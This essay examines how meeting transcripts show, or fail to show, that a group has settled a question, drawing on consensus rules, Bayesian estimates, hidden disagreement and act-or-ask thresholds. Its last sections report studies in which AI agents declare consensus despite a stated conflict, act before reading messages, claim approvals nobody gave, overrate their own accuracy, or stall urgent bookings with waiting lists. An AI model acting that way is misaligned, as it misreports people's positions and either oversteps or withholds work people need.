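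The rule is fairly common. Urfalino cites a study by the political scientists Jürg Steiner and Robert Dorff, who followed a party in a Swiss canton for a year. About a third of the roughly 200 cases they observed fitted none of the ways of deciding they had expected, and they eventually recognised these as uses of the rule. Urfalino also found that the French commission that authorised medicines used the rule until the early 2000s. Someone who searched that commission's transcripts for "yes" might find very little at the point where it approved a drug.

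Krick (2017), in *The Myth of Effective Veto Power under the Rule of Consensus*, describes a better clue to group closure. The chair usually performs a "confirmation act", such as "if there is no further objection, I consider the decision to be taken", and the decision stands unless someone then openly disapproves. Some chairs count a frown or a mumble as open disapproval, while others accept only a well-argued objection.

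To detect closure in such a group, a program would have to find the proposed outcome, the call for objections, the pause and the confirmation, in that order. It would need timings to find the pause and, for some chairs, video to find the frown. Even a correct detection would be little evidence that members support the outcome. Krick notes that the agreement behind such outcomes ranges from full informed consent to, in extreme cases, domination by one party.

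Silence can also contribute to a proposal being dropped instead of adopted. In one of Stevanovic's meetings, a cantor proposes a summer hymn, and the pastor recalls which part of the hymnal it is in but then complains about other hymns. The cantor tries to return to the proposal. Nobody has called for objections, and after 16 seconds of silence the cantor concedes that other hymns would also do.

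The Open Group, which publishes technology standards, warns in a guide against assuming that silence equals agreement and asks for active participation. Wikipedia's page on silence and consensus allows editors to presume consensus from silence in some cases, but this consensus "evaporates" when someone objects or changes the text. One reason is that a lack of replies may only mean that nobody was interested. According to *Silence in WTO*, by Marceau, Walker and Koumadoraki, World Trade Organization members might not respond to every statement or action, but they may also stay silent deliberately to signal their position.

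Because these customs differ, identical transcripts can have different outcomes. Suppose a chair and four members discuss changing their supplier. Two members say "fine by me" and two say nothing. The chair asks for objections, waits, hears none and moves to the next item.

| The group's rule | Is the question settled? |
|---|---|
| Non-opposition | Yes |
| A majority of all five must say yes | No, since only two have |
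| Everyone must say yes | No |
| The chair decides after hearing the others | Not yet, since the chair has not announced a choice |

### How much a "yes" should change the estimate

People in meetings voice apparent assent far more often than they make decisions. In their 16 training meetings from the AMI collection, Germesin and Wilson counted 549 segments of agreement and 1,460 backchannels. Since 72 segments were in both groups, there were 1,937 assent-like segments in total, or about 121 per meeting. Hsueh and Moore's annotators found about four decisions per meeting in their 50 AMI meetings, so there are roughly 30 assent-like segments for each decision.

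This ratio is only a rough guide, because the two counts come from different samples of meetings. Several people may also agree to one decision, so 30 segments per decision does not mean that 29 are irrelevant. And many backchannels are sounds such as "mm-hm" that a well-designed program would ignore. Counting only the segments that annotators marked as agreement leaves about 34 per meeting, or nearly nine per decision.

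Fernández and colleagues labelled agreement with decisions directly and found about 19 such utterances per meeting. When their program looked for them one at a time, using only words, it found 88% of them, but only 18% of its flags were correct, even with a 20-second margin. At those rates, it would raise about 90 flags per meeting to find 17 of the 19 utterances.

Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence should change an estimate. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

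- odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence if settled) / P(evidence if not settled)

Suppose, using invented figures, a group settles 20% of the questions it discusses, so the odds that a question was settled are 0.20/0.80, or 0.25, before any evidence. Somebody expresses agreement with a proposal in 95% of the settled discussions and 70% of the unsettled ones. Somebody reads back the decision ("So we're taking the twenty-first, and Tom will book it") in 40% of the settled discussions and 4% of the unsettled ones.

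| Evidence | If settled | If not settled | Ratio | Probability that the question is settled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | | 20% |
| Somebody assents | 95% | 70% | 1.36 | 25% |
| Nobody assents | 5% | 30% | 0.17 | 4% |
| Somebody reads back the decision | 40% | 4% | 10 | 71% |
| Nobody reads it back | 60% | 96% | 0.63 | 14% |

Of 100 discussions, 20 are settled, and 19 of those contain assent, but so do 56 of the 80 unsettled ones. Assent therefore raises the probability that a question is settled only from 20% to about 25%. The read-back occurs in only 8 settled discussions but in only about 3 unsettled ones, so it raises the probability to about 71%. The increase depends on how much more often the evidence occurs in settled discussions than in unsettled ones. A program that relied on read-backs alone would still miss 12 of the 20 settled questions.

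With these figures, the absence of assent is more informative than its presence. If nobody says yes, the probability of closure falls to 4%, so a program could rule out discussions that contain no assent. This would fail badly in a group that treats a proposal as accepted when nobody objects, because a lack of spoken assent is normal there.

Many weak signs of agreement do not necessarily add up to a strong one, because people's responses are seldom independent once we know whether the question is settled. If they were independent, and each "yes" had the same ratio of 1.36, ten people saying yes would multiply the odds by 1.36 ten times, raising the probability that the question is settled from 20% to about 84%.

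People hear one another, so the second person may say yes because the first did. They may also all be agreeable by habit, or all be responding to a manager's friendly tone. In the extreme case, the other nine always copy the first speaker. Ten assents then occur as often as one, in 95% of settled discussions and 70% of unsettled ones, and the probability that the discussion is settled stays at about 25%. Real groups probably fall somewhere between 25% and the 84% that independent answers would give, and closer to 25% when everyone answers within a few seconds.

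The ten responses can also all come from people without the authority to decide. If Lena has to approve the deposit, agreement from ten colleagues leaves the question as open as agreement from two. Her approval would add much more evidence that the group has decided than an eleventh "yeah" would. So would acceptance from someone who had argued against the date a minute earlier, because that person is clearly not copying the others.

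### Why agreement still helps to find decisions

When Fernández and colleagues removed agreement from their detector, it became worse at finding decision discussions. This is a reasonable objection to treating agreement as weak evidence, because leaving out weak evidence should have made little difference.

Finding a decision discussion and showing that the group settled the question require different comparisons. A detector has to distinguish decision discussions from everything else in the meeting, including presentations, jokes and long explanations during which listeners express little agreement. Showing closure requires distinguishing settled discussions from those in which people considered a proposal and left it open, which also contain proposals and agreement.

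Invented figures again show the difference. Suppose that agreement occurs in 95% of the half-minute windows in which a group makes a decision and in 38% of all other windows. The ratio is 2.5, so if 20% of windows contain a decision, agreement raises the probability for a given window to 38%. The program can do better by combining agreement with other clues, such as a proposal a few seconds earlier. Now suppose that the program looks only at discussions of proposals, 20% of which end in closure, and that agreement occurs in 95% of the settled discussions and 70% of the unsettled ones. Agreement then raises the probability of closure only to 25%.

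Fernández and colleagues did not label discussions that ended with the question open, so the labels in this research can't be used to measure how much the rate of agreement differs between settled and open discussions. Researchers could measure both rates by asking participants, straight after a meeting, which of the questions they discussed were settled and by whom, and then counting how often people had said yes in each kind of discussion.

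## Disagreement that the transcript does not show

People can all believe they have settled a question and still disagree about it. They may understand the agreed words differently. If the team agrees to cut the training day to "half a day", Maya may plan for the morning while Tom books a train that arrives at noon. They may also understand the words the same way but privately oppose the plan, as Priya would if she said "fine by me" to a date she thought was a mistake.

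Different understandings are easier to uncover than private opposition. Maya and Tom have nothing to hide, so asking each of them when the day starts would expose the problem. Priya chose not to say what she thinks, and she may give the same polite answer if someone asks again, particularly if her colleagues will see it.

### Private opposition

One cause of private opposition is pluralistic ignorance, in which members of a group misjudge what the others think. This happens if Priya and Tom both oppose the date but each believes the other's "fine by me". If Priya knows that Tom opposes it too but keeps quiet to please Maya, that is not pluralistic ignorance, because she has not misjudged his opinion.

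Miller and McFarland (2024) give a classroom example in *When Social Comparison Goes Awry*, a reissue of an older chapter. A professor pauses during a difficult lecture to ask for questions. The students are confused but look calm, and they glance around to see how the others are coping. Nobody raises a hand, and the students misinterpret one another's silence.

In *Pluralistic Ignorance and the Perpetuation of Social Norms by Unwitting Actors*, Prentice and Miller (1996) trace many cases of pluralistic ignorance to people's wish to be good group members. People follow a norm for that reason, but assume that others who follow it believe in it. The chapter's two examples are college students' attitudes to drinking on campus and schoolchildren's gender stereotypes.

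This research is good evidence that people can be wrong about what their own group thinks. But it concerns lasting social norms, so it does not show how often colleagues accept a proposal that most of them oppose. According to *Pluralistic ignorance*, a history of the concept, researchers studied it for over 75 years before applying it to management.

The most famous account of a group deciding on something that nobody wanted is an anecdote in Harvey (1974), *The Abilene Paradox*. On a hot Sunday in Coleman, Texas, Harvey's father-in-law suggested driving 53 miles to Abilene for dinner. Harvey's wife said it sounded like a great idea. Harvey said it sounded good to him if his mother-in-law wanted to go, and she said she did. After a miserable trip, all four said they would rather have stayed at home. The father-in-law had suggested it only because he thought the others might be bored.

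A decision detector would find a proposal and three clear agreements in this conversation. It would correctly identify the family's decision to go, but anyone who inferred from the agreements that they wanted to go would be wrong about all four of them.

The story is weak evidence even about this family, because people who have just had a bad trip may forget that they were mildly in favour of it. Harvey's business example is better evidence. A consultant privately interviewed the president, the vice-president for research and the research manager of a company that Harvey calls Ozyx. Each said that an expensive research project would fail, and each had kept this from the other two. They then met and voted unanimously to fund it for another year. They had given their private opinions before the failure, so hindsight cannot explain them.

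Harvey also applies the idea to the Watergate scandal, using testimony to a Senate committee. The witnesses had an obvious reason to claim they had never liked the plan, and one also said they had thought the information could be useful. Harvey chose all of these cases to illustrate the paradox. They show how it can happen but not how often, so they do not support his claim that failing to manage agreement is the most pressing problem of modern organisations.

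Public agreement may not usually conceal opposition. The Reddit users in Goglia and colleagues' study tended to disagree with the majority, but they were anonymous and had little to lose. Disagreeing may be much riskier for someone whose manager is in the room.

### Comparing participants' own accounts

Different understandings of a decision are easier to measure, because people are usually willing to write down what they think the group decided. Participants in the AMI role-play did this at the end of each meeting. Their summaries are useful because most other labels on these recordings come from people who did not take part in the meetings.

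In *Automatic Prediction of Consistency among Team Members' Understanding of Group Decisions*, Kim and Shah had two annotators compare participants' summaries of 140 discussion points, each a stretch of conversation about one topic. The summaries matched for 93 points and differed for 47, about a third. The annotators' kappa was 0.73, which is fairly good for this kind of judgement.

The true rate of misunderstanding may be lower than a third. A point counted as inconsistent if even one summary differed, and the writer of that summary may have forgotten a detail that was clear during the meeting. But matching summaries can also hide a misunderstanding, since Maya and Tom would both write "half a day".

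Kim and Shah then tried to predict these differences from the conversation alone. Their program tracks whether someone offers each option while the group is still exchanging information or afterward, and whether anyone commits to it. It also uses nods and head shakes. They trained one statistical model on the sequences of these events in consistent discussions and another on the sequences in inconsistent ones. The program classifies a new discussion as consistent or inconsistent according to which model gives its sequence a higher probability.

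The program was right 64.2% of the time, less than the 66.4% it would have scored by always answering "consistent". It found about 26 of the 47 inconsistent points and wrongly flagged about 29 consistent ones, for an F1 of 0.51. Flagging every point would have given an F1 of 0.50.

Qin, Wang and Kim, in *Joint Modeling of Content and Discourse Relations in Dialogues*, used richer evidence on 129 of these discussions. Their features included the structure of the argument, such as whether positive feedback followed when someone elaborated on an idea, and how much other people picked up the main speaker's vocabulary. Their best classifier was correct on 88 discussions (68.2%), compared with 86 (66.7%) for always answering "consistent". It did find some of the inconsistent discussions, but these results suggest that the conversation gives only weak evidence of whether people will leave with the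 same understanding.

A weak predictor may still be useful if its mistakes do little harm. *Improving Team's Consistency of Understanding in Meetings* (Kim and Shah, 2016) built its model into a system that suggested review topics to teams planning a response to an imaginary emergency. If the system picks a topic that everyone already understands, the team loses only a little time. In an experiment with 30 participants, measures of the teams' understanding were 17.5% higher with this system than with a baseline interactive system.

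### Tracking common ground

Other researchers try to track common ground throughout a conversation, which is what participants believe they have mutually accepted. For example, when Maya proposes the bigger room, a tracker records her proposal. When Tom says "yeah", the tracker records that Maya and Tom have accepted it but Priya has not. Some systems model each person's view of the common ground separately, since Tom may think a point is settled when Priya doesn't.

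*Illusion of Alignment*, a 2026 paper by Liu, Luo and colleagues, reviews this research. TRACE, a 2025 system, tracks common ground in real time using speech and other signals. A 2025 annotation scheme by Li, Gatt and Poesio covers misunderstandings in the map task, where one person describes a route to another whose map is slightly different. The maps help show what each person was referring to, but an office meeting has no equivalent.

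Liu and colleagues argue that these methods depend on a visible sign of trouble, such as a hesitation or a gesture. Maya and Tom show no such sign when they agree on "half a day". A tracker would record that both accepted those words, and nothing later in the transcript would correct the record.

### Asking questions that separate interpretations

Liu and colleagues therefore look for evidence outside the transcript. In their opening example, a technical lead tells an engineer to learn Torch, a programming tool, before debugging some software, and the engineer agrees. A week later, the engineer has prepared for PyTorch, the modern version, but the client's software uses the old one. Their method would try to catch this straight after the conversation:

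1. A language model reads the transcript, along with any public information about each person's role and expertise. It looks for places where people seemed to agree and writes a few multiple-choice questions about what they meant.
2. Each participant answers the questions separately.
3. A program compares the answers. If two people chose different options, the question has exposed a possible disagreement.
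4. The participants judge whether the difference is genuine or has some other cause, such as badly written options.

The model only has to guess where people might disagree, and their answers show whether they do. For the training day, a good question would be "When do you expect the half-day to start?", with nine o'clock and one o'clock among the options.

Liu and colleagues had GPT-5.4 write 300 two-person dialogues for comparing models, so that they would know the hidden disagreements in advance. For each dialogue, GPT-5.4 first invented each person's public role, private goals and unstated assumptions, and several disagreements between the two. It then wrote a conversation in which the two people never openly debate those disagreements.

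In one dialogue, Nina, a product manager, and Leo, a data scientist, agree to "refresh the graph" that their fraud-detection software uses. Nina means running the existing program on cleaner recent data, while Leo means changing how the program builds the graph. They also agree to test the result on "the last two weeks". Nina means the last two calendar weeks, while Leo means the latest two weeks with complete records. Only 24.2% of the disagreements in the collection are about the definition of a term. Others are about, for example, the standard for success or how far a plan extends.

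Another model, Gemini 3 Flash, played both participants and answered the questions. GPT-5.4 then judged whether each difference was meaningful, hidden and new, and whether it matched a planted disagreement. Precision is the share of questions that passed and matched a planted disagreement, excluding questions that passed but exposed an unplanted difference. Recall is the share of planted disagreements that the questions found.

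| Model and method | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, listing disagreements directly | 35.8% | 32.4% | 0.338 |
| GPT-5.4, listing disagreements directly | 29.6% | 36.1% | 0.322 |
| Qwen3-8B, writing questions | 37.5% | 23.3% | 0.280 |
| GPT-5.4, writing questions | 44.7% | 57.7% | 0.495 |
| IoA-Prober-8B, writing questions | 50.5% | 53.9% | 0.518 |
| GPT-5.4, writing questions with private context | 85.3% | 83.9% | 0.844 |

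Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the nine models when they simply listed the disagreements. All nine scored higher when they wrote questions instead, by an average of 13.5 F1 points. Liu and colleagues trained IoA-Prober-8B for this task from Qwen3-8B, a fairly small model with 8 billion parameters. It scored nearly twice as high as Qwen3-8B and also scored higher than GPT-5.4, though the difference from GPT-5.4 was not statistically significant (p = 0.14). A sample of 60 dialogues that people checked had an average of four planted disagreements per dialogue. At that rate, the trained model writes four or five questions per dialogue and finds about two of the four disagreements.

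In the last row of the table, GPT-5.4 could also read the participants' private goals, assumptions and inner thoughts. With this information, even the untrained Qwen3-8B reached 0.764, far above GPT-5.4 without it. This suggests that models fail mainly because the transcript lacks the information they need, and less because they reason badly about what it contains.

However, the size of the improvement is weak evidence about real meetings, because the simulated participants based their answers on the same private descriptions, so a model that reads them has nearly been given the answers. Skill also matters to some extent, since training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 0.280 to 0.518 without giving it any private information at test time.

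### Weaknesses of the artificial test

GPT-5.4 planted the disagreements, wrote the dialogues and judged the questions, and it was also one of the models tested. The trained model first learned from GPT-5.4's questions. It was then rewarded for questions that divided participants simulated by Gemini 3 Flash, which also simulated the participants in the final test. Some of the trained model's improvement could therefore come from learning how GPT-5.4 plants disagreements and how Gemini 3 Flash responds to questions.

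Liu and colleagues had Gemini 3.1 Pro and two doctoral students check the quality of the dialogues. The students rated them 2.39 out of 3 for naturalness and 2.45 for how well they hid the disagreements, somewhat lower than Gemini's 2.60 and 2.77. Shuffling the questions and options left the outcome the same for more than 92% of questions, but the participants were simulated, and real people may be less stable.

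One of the judge's rulings on the dialogue between Nina and Leo is also questionable. They had agreed to reduce "redundant output", which Nina took to mean repetitive cases in the analysts' queue and Leo took to mean repeated links in the graph. GPT-5.4 and the trained model each asked about this phrase, and each time Nina and Leo gave different answers. The judge linked both questions to the same planted disagreement, but it accepted the trained model's question as exposing a hidden difference and rejected GPT-5.4's because it considered the difference already visible in the transcript. The two questions had different options, which may have affected the ruling, but the transcript was the same. One example does not show how common such inconsistency is, but it is a reason not to read much into differences of one or two points.

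Planting disagreements gives researchers a list of correct answers, but only for the kinds of disagreement they thought to plant. Long projects may produce other kinds, as small differences accumulate over several meetings. The newest models tested were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Newer models may guess better, but they would also lack the private information.

### Eighteen real meetings

Liu and colleagues also tried the method on 18 real working meetings with 43 participants, mostly discussions of research and software. The meetings lasted 35 minutes on average, and ten had only two people. Three models each wrote a set of questions for every meeting, using a manual transcript and no information about the participants. The participants answered all three sets without knowing which model had written which, then judged every question on which their answers differed.

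The trained model exposed 2.89 confirmed disagreements per meeting, compared with 1.89 for GPT-5.4 and 1.67 for the untrained Qwen3-8B. These figures count a disagreement as confirmed if at least one participant called it valid. The table converts the published rates into totals for all 18 meetings and includes two stricter rules:

| Model | Questions with different answers | Valid to at least one person | Valid to a majority | Valid to everyone |
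|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 34 | 30 | 20 | 13 |
| GPT-5.4 | 36 | 34 | 22 | 11 |
| IoA-Prober-8B | 55 | 52 | 34 | 22 |

For 30 of the trained model's 52 confirmed questions, at least one participant did not consider the disagreement valid. Participants could indicate this with labels such as "already discussed" or "no meaningful distinction". Liu and colleagues defend the lenient rule by arguing that the person with the unusual interpretation may be the only one who recognises it. That is reasonable, but the rule also admits questions that only one person misread. Under the strictest rule, the trained model still found 1.22 disagreements per meeting, and this is a better figure to quote for disagreements that everyone recognised.

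The trained model's advantage over GPT-5.4 is probably real, since it was statistically significant under all three rules. It came from writing more questions that divided people. The share of those questions that someone called valid was about 94% for both models.

A more serious problem is that asking a question can create a disagreement. Suppose neither Tom nor Priya has thought about whether the training day should include a test. Someone asks them, and all three options sound plausible. If each person picks one at random, Tom and Priya will differ two times out of three, and a group of three people will not all give the same answer eight times out of nine. Liu and colleagues instruct the model to make every option plausible, which avoids giving away the answer but also makes such splits more likely. Tom and Priya might then call the difference genuine, although they had no views on the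 test until they were asked. They would have found a gap in their plan, which is useful, but not a misunderstanding about what they had agreed.

Together, the three models found 87 distinct disagreements, according to a GPT-5.4 judge that merged the duplicates. At least 68 of these came from only one model. If the disagreements already existed, so little overlap suggests that the meetings contained many more that none of the models found. A more worrying explanation is that almost any pointed question can split a group, which would also produce little overlap.

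An experiment with teams of language models gives some evidence that the differences matter. The teams worked on 65 problems, and each member had part of the necessary information. They solved 24.6% of the problems after an ordinary discussion and 35.4% when they also discussed the differences exposed by the trained model's questions. Questions from the untrained Qwen3-8B led to nearly as much extra discussion, but the teams solved only 27.7%, so the content of the questions seems to have helped. However, team members had different information by design, so there was always a difference to find.

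A study of people could separate the explanations more directly. Researchers could ask participants to describe the plan in their own words, then give them multiple-choice questions about it and repeat those questions a few days later. Participants who had a definite understanding should repeat their answers more often than those who guessed. Questions about points that the group had spelled out in full would show how often people differ through carelessness alone.

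The meetings provide even less evidence of private opposition. Participants knew that the system would show them which questions had divided the group, so someone in Priya's position had a reason to stay quiet again. People are more likely to stay quiet if a manager can see their answers. Liu and colleagues advise against using the method to monitor people without their knowledge or to assess their performance, partly because a model's inferences about private motives are only guesses.

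### Closure without a shared understanding

Suppose a committee of five votes unanimously to "cut travel by 10%", and the chair declares the motion carried. Three members think they have voted to spend less, and the other two think they have voted for fewer trips. Under the committee's rules, the motion is valid whatever each member had in mind, so the committee has reached closure and the motion binds everyone.

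But the committee has not decided whether it may take the same number of trips at lower cost, because nobody raised the question. If it comes up in March, the members will have to decide it then, though each may sincerely remember having already done so.

Private opposition does not necessarily undo a decision either. Harvey's family did decide to go to Abilene, just as a group that uses the non-opposition rule can decide despite silent doubts. A group can adopt a stricter rule, such as letting members reopen a matter if they misunderstood what they were voting on.

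A record of the vote can therefore safely state that the committee adopted a motion to "cut travel by 10%", but it would be wrong to say that all five members agreed to spend 10% less, even though they all voted yes.

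## Confirming a detected decision before relying on it

Fernández and colleagues' best detector had a precision of 43% on AMI meetings, so 57 of every 100 half-minute windows it flagged contained no decision. Someone browsing an archive could reject all 57 in under ten minutes, at ten seconds each, but a program that placed an order for every flag would place 57 orders that nobody had decided on. It might also place some of the other orders twice, because a typical decision discussion in these meetings lasts about 50 seconds and so covers more than one window.

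### Tracing a decision with automatic summaries

In *Extrinsic Summarization Evaluation*, Murray, Kleinbauer and colleagues (2009) tested how well people can trace a decision through old meetings, a task they call a decision audit. They gave 50 people 45 minutes with the recordings of one AMI team's four meetings. Each person had to write a paragraph or two on how the team had separated the remote control's common functions from its rare ones, including which alternatives the team rejected and why.

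The team's plan changed as the project went on. The team discussed making two remotes in the first meeting and adding a sliding compartment in the second. It chose an on-screen menu in the third and settled the details in the fourth. Anyone who read only the first two transcripts would have reported a plan that the team later dropped.

All the participants had a transcript, audio and video. They worked in five groups of ten, and each group had a different aid for finding the relevant passages. The extracts consisted of dialogue acts that a program had selected, and they contained about a third of each meeting's words. Judges counted how many points from a prepared list each answer contained.

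| Aid | Transcript | Points found | Minutes before writing | Clicks on audio or video controls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 keywords per meeting | Manual | 4.25 | 16.3 | 15.4 |
| Automatic extracts | Speech recognition | 5.05 | 17.1 | 40.4 |
| Automatic extracts | Manual | 7.2 | 13.9 | 14.4 |
| Partly automatic summaries | Manual | 7.4 | 10.2 | 20.6 |
| Summaries written by people | Manual | 9.45 | 8.6 | 16.6 |

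The human-written summaries had a separate section for decisions, a large advantage in this task. Even so, some people in that group found only one or two points, while others found 16 or 17. The list must therefore have had at least 17 points, so the group found at most 56% of them on average.

People given extracts from a speech recognition transcript, which had about 39% of words wrong, used the recording more than twice as much as people given the same kind of extract from a manual transcript. They also found fewer points (5.05 versus 7.2), but the difference was not statistically significant, so Murray and colleagues conclude that extracts remain very valuable despite such errors. With ten people per group, the lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that the errors did little harm. The only significant difference in points found was between human summaries and keywords, so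 the apparent benefit of automatic extracts could also be due to chance.

The participants also judged their own answers poorly. Their ratings of how fully they had completed the task correlated only weakly (0.39) with the points they found, and a fair number who found few points rated themselves highly, perhaps because they did not realise how much relevant discussion they had missed. A person checking a detected decision can make the same mistake by stopping after one clear "let's do it".

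### When to act and when to ask

A person or program that can act on a detected decision can usually ask the group first. Let *p* be the probability that the decision is real, *L* the loss from acting on a false one, and *k* the cost of asking, including people's time and any delay. Acting without asking has an expected loss of (1 − *p*)*L*, and asking costs *k* whether or not the decision is real. It is therefore better to act without asking only when:

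- (1 − *p*)*L* < *k*, or equivalently *p* > 1 − *k*/*L*

If a wrong action is 20 times as bad as asking a question, *p* must exceed 0.95 to justify acting without asking. The threshold is 0.75 at a ratio of 4 and 0.99 at a ratio of 100. If a flag has a 43% chance of being right, acting on it without asking is justified only if *L* is less than about 1.75 times *k*. Bookmarking a recording easily meets this condition, but making a payment hardly ever would.

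*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that can either act or refer a case to a person. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey of classifiers that may decline to answer, traces the idea to work by Chow in 1970. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives a version for more than two possible answers, in which the classifier declines unless one of them is probable enough. This is useful when "let's do that" could refer to several proposals. If the likeliest meaning has a probability of 60%, a program should ask before any action where a mistake would be serious, even if it is certain that the group decided something.

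The rule assumes that people answer the confirmation question correctly. If they wrongly confirm a quarter of false decisions, perhaps out of politeness, asking prevents only three-quarters of the losses. With *L* at 20 times *k*, the threshold then falls from 0.95 to about 0.93. It makes sense to improve the question, since asking it has become less useful.

The rule also leaves out the option of ignoring a flag. By the earlier estimate, Fernández and colleagues' detector would flag about 29 windows in a half-hour meeting, and people asked to confirm all 29 would soon approve them without reading them. A program should merge neighbouring flags and drop those least likely to be decisions before asking anyone to confirm the rest.

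### Why F1 does not supply *p*

Fernández and colleagues' detector had 43% precision and 88% recall. If those figures were reversed, its F1 would be the same, but 88% of its flags would be correct instead of 43%. The F1 alone is therefore not enough to decide whether to trust a flag.

Precision is closer to what the rule needs, but it is an average over strong and weak flags, and it can change when decisions are rarer or people talk differently. A group can get a better estimate by calibrating the detector on its own meetings. After each meeting, the participants say which of the flagged decisions they had really made. The group then sorts the flags by the detector's confidence score and works out the share that were real in each band. With invented results for 400 flags:

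| Detector's score | Flags | Real decisions | Estimated *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1.0 | 80 | 68 | 85% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 120 | 66 | 55% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 200 | 38 | 19% |
| All | 400 | 172 | 43% |

The overall precision is still 43%, but the program can act on flags in the top band without asking when *L* is less than about 6.7 times *k*. No band reaches 95% precision, so the program should always ask when a mistake is 20 times as bad as a question. It should ask even when the detector gives a score of 0.95, because only 85% of flags with such scores were real.

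A group would need at least 59 correct flags in a row to be reasonably confident that *p* is above 0.95, because a band in which exactly 95% of flags are correct would still produce 58 in a row about 5% of the time. At four decisions per meeting, that takes about 15 meetings. The participants should also judge the exact action that the program proposes, since a real decision with the wrong date can do as much harm as a false one. If the group gets a new chair or changes its speech recogniser, it should check the figures again.

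Asking a language model to judge its own reliability is a poor way to estimate *p*. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight models on predicting recorded human decisions, such as whether a lender approved a loan. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to refer a case to a person. The models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%, while their actual accuracy was 75% to 80%. None of the tasks involved meetings, and newer models may be better calibrated. But if a model overestimates *p* by ten points and acts at an apparent 0.95, the true probability is 0.85. If *L* is 20 times *k*, the expected loss from acting is then 3*k*, compared with *k* for asking.

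Models can apply the rule well when given the probability. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju trained Qwen3.5-9B to calculate the expected cost from an accuracy figure in its prompt, and it made almost no mistakes, even on a kind of task left out of its training. Without the figure, it made one up, and its choices were right only about 84% of the time. *Calibrate-Then-Act* (2026) also gives a model the estimated chances of answering a question correctly now and after looking something up, so the model only has to choose whether to answer or look something up first.

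### Do agents ask before they act?

In recent tests, AI agents that serve several people often committed too early. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had 26 models schedule meetings for simulated users, who did not always reveal their availability at the start. The best model, GLM-5.3, found a time that suited everyone in 80.1% of cases, compared with 68.5% for GPT-5.6-Sol. GLM-5.3 succeeded in 85.2% of cases when users disclosed their full availability at once and 75.0% when they disclosed only part of it. An older model, Llama-3-70B, often chose a time before asking for missing availability, and in one case it declared a consensus although a participant had stated a conflict.

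These failure rates include conversations in which the agent never settled on a time, so they are not rates of false consensus. Scheduling also has an unusually clear test of success, because an agent can check a proposed time against each person's calendar. No comparable record shows whether everyone has accepted a budget.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether models follow the right person when instructions conflict. The best model, Gemini-3-Pro, scored an F1 of 0.97 at choosing which instructions to accept. However, the test gave the models each user's level of authority, which is often the hardest thing to find out from a meeting.

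*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) studies groups in which each simulated user has a separate agent. In one set of tasks, the agents share a food order or a booking, and one user has a specific request, such as wanting only a side dish. In 94% to 99% of the runs that ended in an order or booking, someone had sent the request to the agent that placed the order or booking. But that agent had the message in its context in only 47% to 67% of those runs. The final order met the request 56% to 68% of the time when the message was in the agent's context, and 19% to 36% of the time when it wasn't.

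They then reran failed cases with different safeguards. The table shows how often the new run respected the request:

| Safeguard | Claude Opus 5 | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| None (a plain rerun) | 45.5% | 30.3% |
| Only a lead agent may place the order | 47.4% | 29.4% |
| No order until the agent has read its messages | 73.1% | 62.3% |
| Also notes on each item and acknowledgements from the users' agents | 78.9% | 72.0% |

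The plain rerun is the right comparison because many failures disappear by chance on a second attempt. Blocking the order until the agent had read its messages added about 28 percentage points for Opus 5 and 32 for Sonnet 5. The further gain from acknowledgements is less certain because the margins of error overlap. In a separate test, written rules against placing orders early helped, but the teams still did much worse than a single agent serving everyone. Builders of such an assistant should therefore enforce the check in software rather than rely on the agent to follow an instruction.

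Agents also made claims about people that their information did not support, in 58% of Opus 5's team runs and 53% of Sonnet 5's. Opus 5 judged all of these runs, including its own, and Paliskara and colleagues did not check its judgements against human ones. The finding is still a good reason to require an approver's own reply. For example, an agent's statement that "Lena has approved it" should not be enough to release a payment.

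Too much caution can also do harm. In another of their tests, agents tried to get urgent patients appointments at a full clinic. Sonnet 5's agents often offered a waiting list or advice instead of a booking, and Opus 5's often booked a later day. Instructions to book the same day and finish before ending the call, along with advice on using information from relatives, raised Opus 5's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%. When delay is this harmful, *k* is high, and the rule favours acting on less certain evidence.

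An assistant that takes part in a meeting also has to choose when to interrupt. *ProACT* (2026) has the assistant choose at each turn between staying silent and messaging the group, and considers a message appropriate only if the conversation is breaking down and the group is not already repairing it. This favours asking one question at the end of an agenda item over asking one after every "yeah". *Jarvis* (2026) tested a speech agent that, in some sessions, waited for permission before correcting a fact. In ten cases, a participant supplied the fact while the agent was waiting, which made the agent's contribution redundant but did little harm compared with a mistaken order.

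*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has an agent rate separately how much a request leaves unstated and how confident it is in its next action. The agent must ask for clarification once the first rating reaches a set threshold. Separate ratings would also help after a meeting, when an agent may be certain that it can book a room but not know which room the group meant.

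### Six checks, in order

One person or program can do the first checks below without taking up anyone else's time. If an early check shows that the group dropped the plan, the rest are unnecessary. This order is meant to save people's time, but no experiment has established that it is the best one.

| Check | What it establishes | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Find the exact wording | What people said, including conditions and hedges | The transcript is wrong, or "that" fits several proposals |
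| 2. Look for later reversals | Whether the decision still stands in the available record | The group changed its mind on a call that nobody recorded |
| 3. Identify who may decide and who was absent | Whether the people who agreed could settle the question | The written rule is out of date or differs from the group's custom |
| 4. Read the decision back and invite objections | Whether the people asked accept one specific wording | People answer politely, skim the message or understand the words differently |
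| 5. Record the answer | Who accepted which wording, and when | The record leaves out a condition or a later correction |
| 6. Have the minutes approved | That the group accepts the record as accurate | Members approve minutes they haven't read, or approval comes too late to stop an action |

The third check is easy where a Wikipedia administrator or the chair of an IETF working group declares the outcome. Elsewhere, someone has to know the group's rule before the fourth check, because the rule determines whether silence counts as acceptance. When a phrase could have two meanings, the read-back can include a multiple-choice question.

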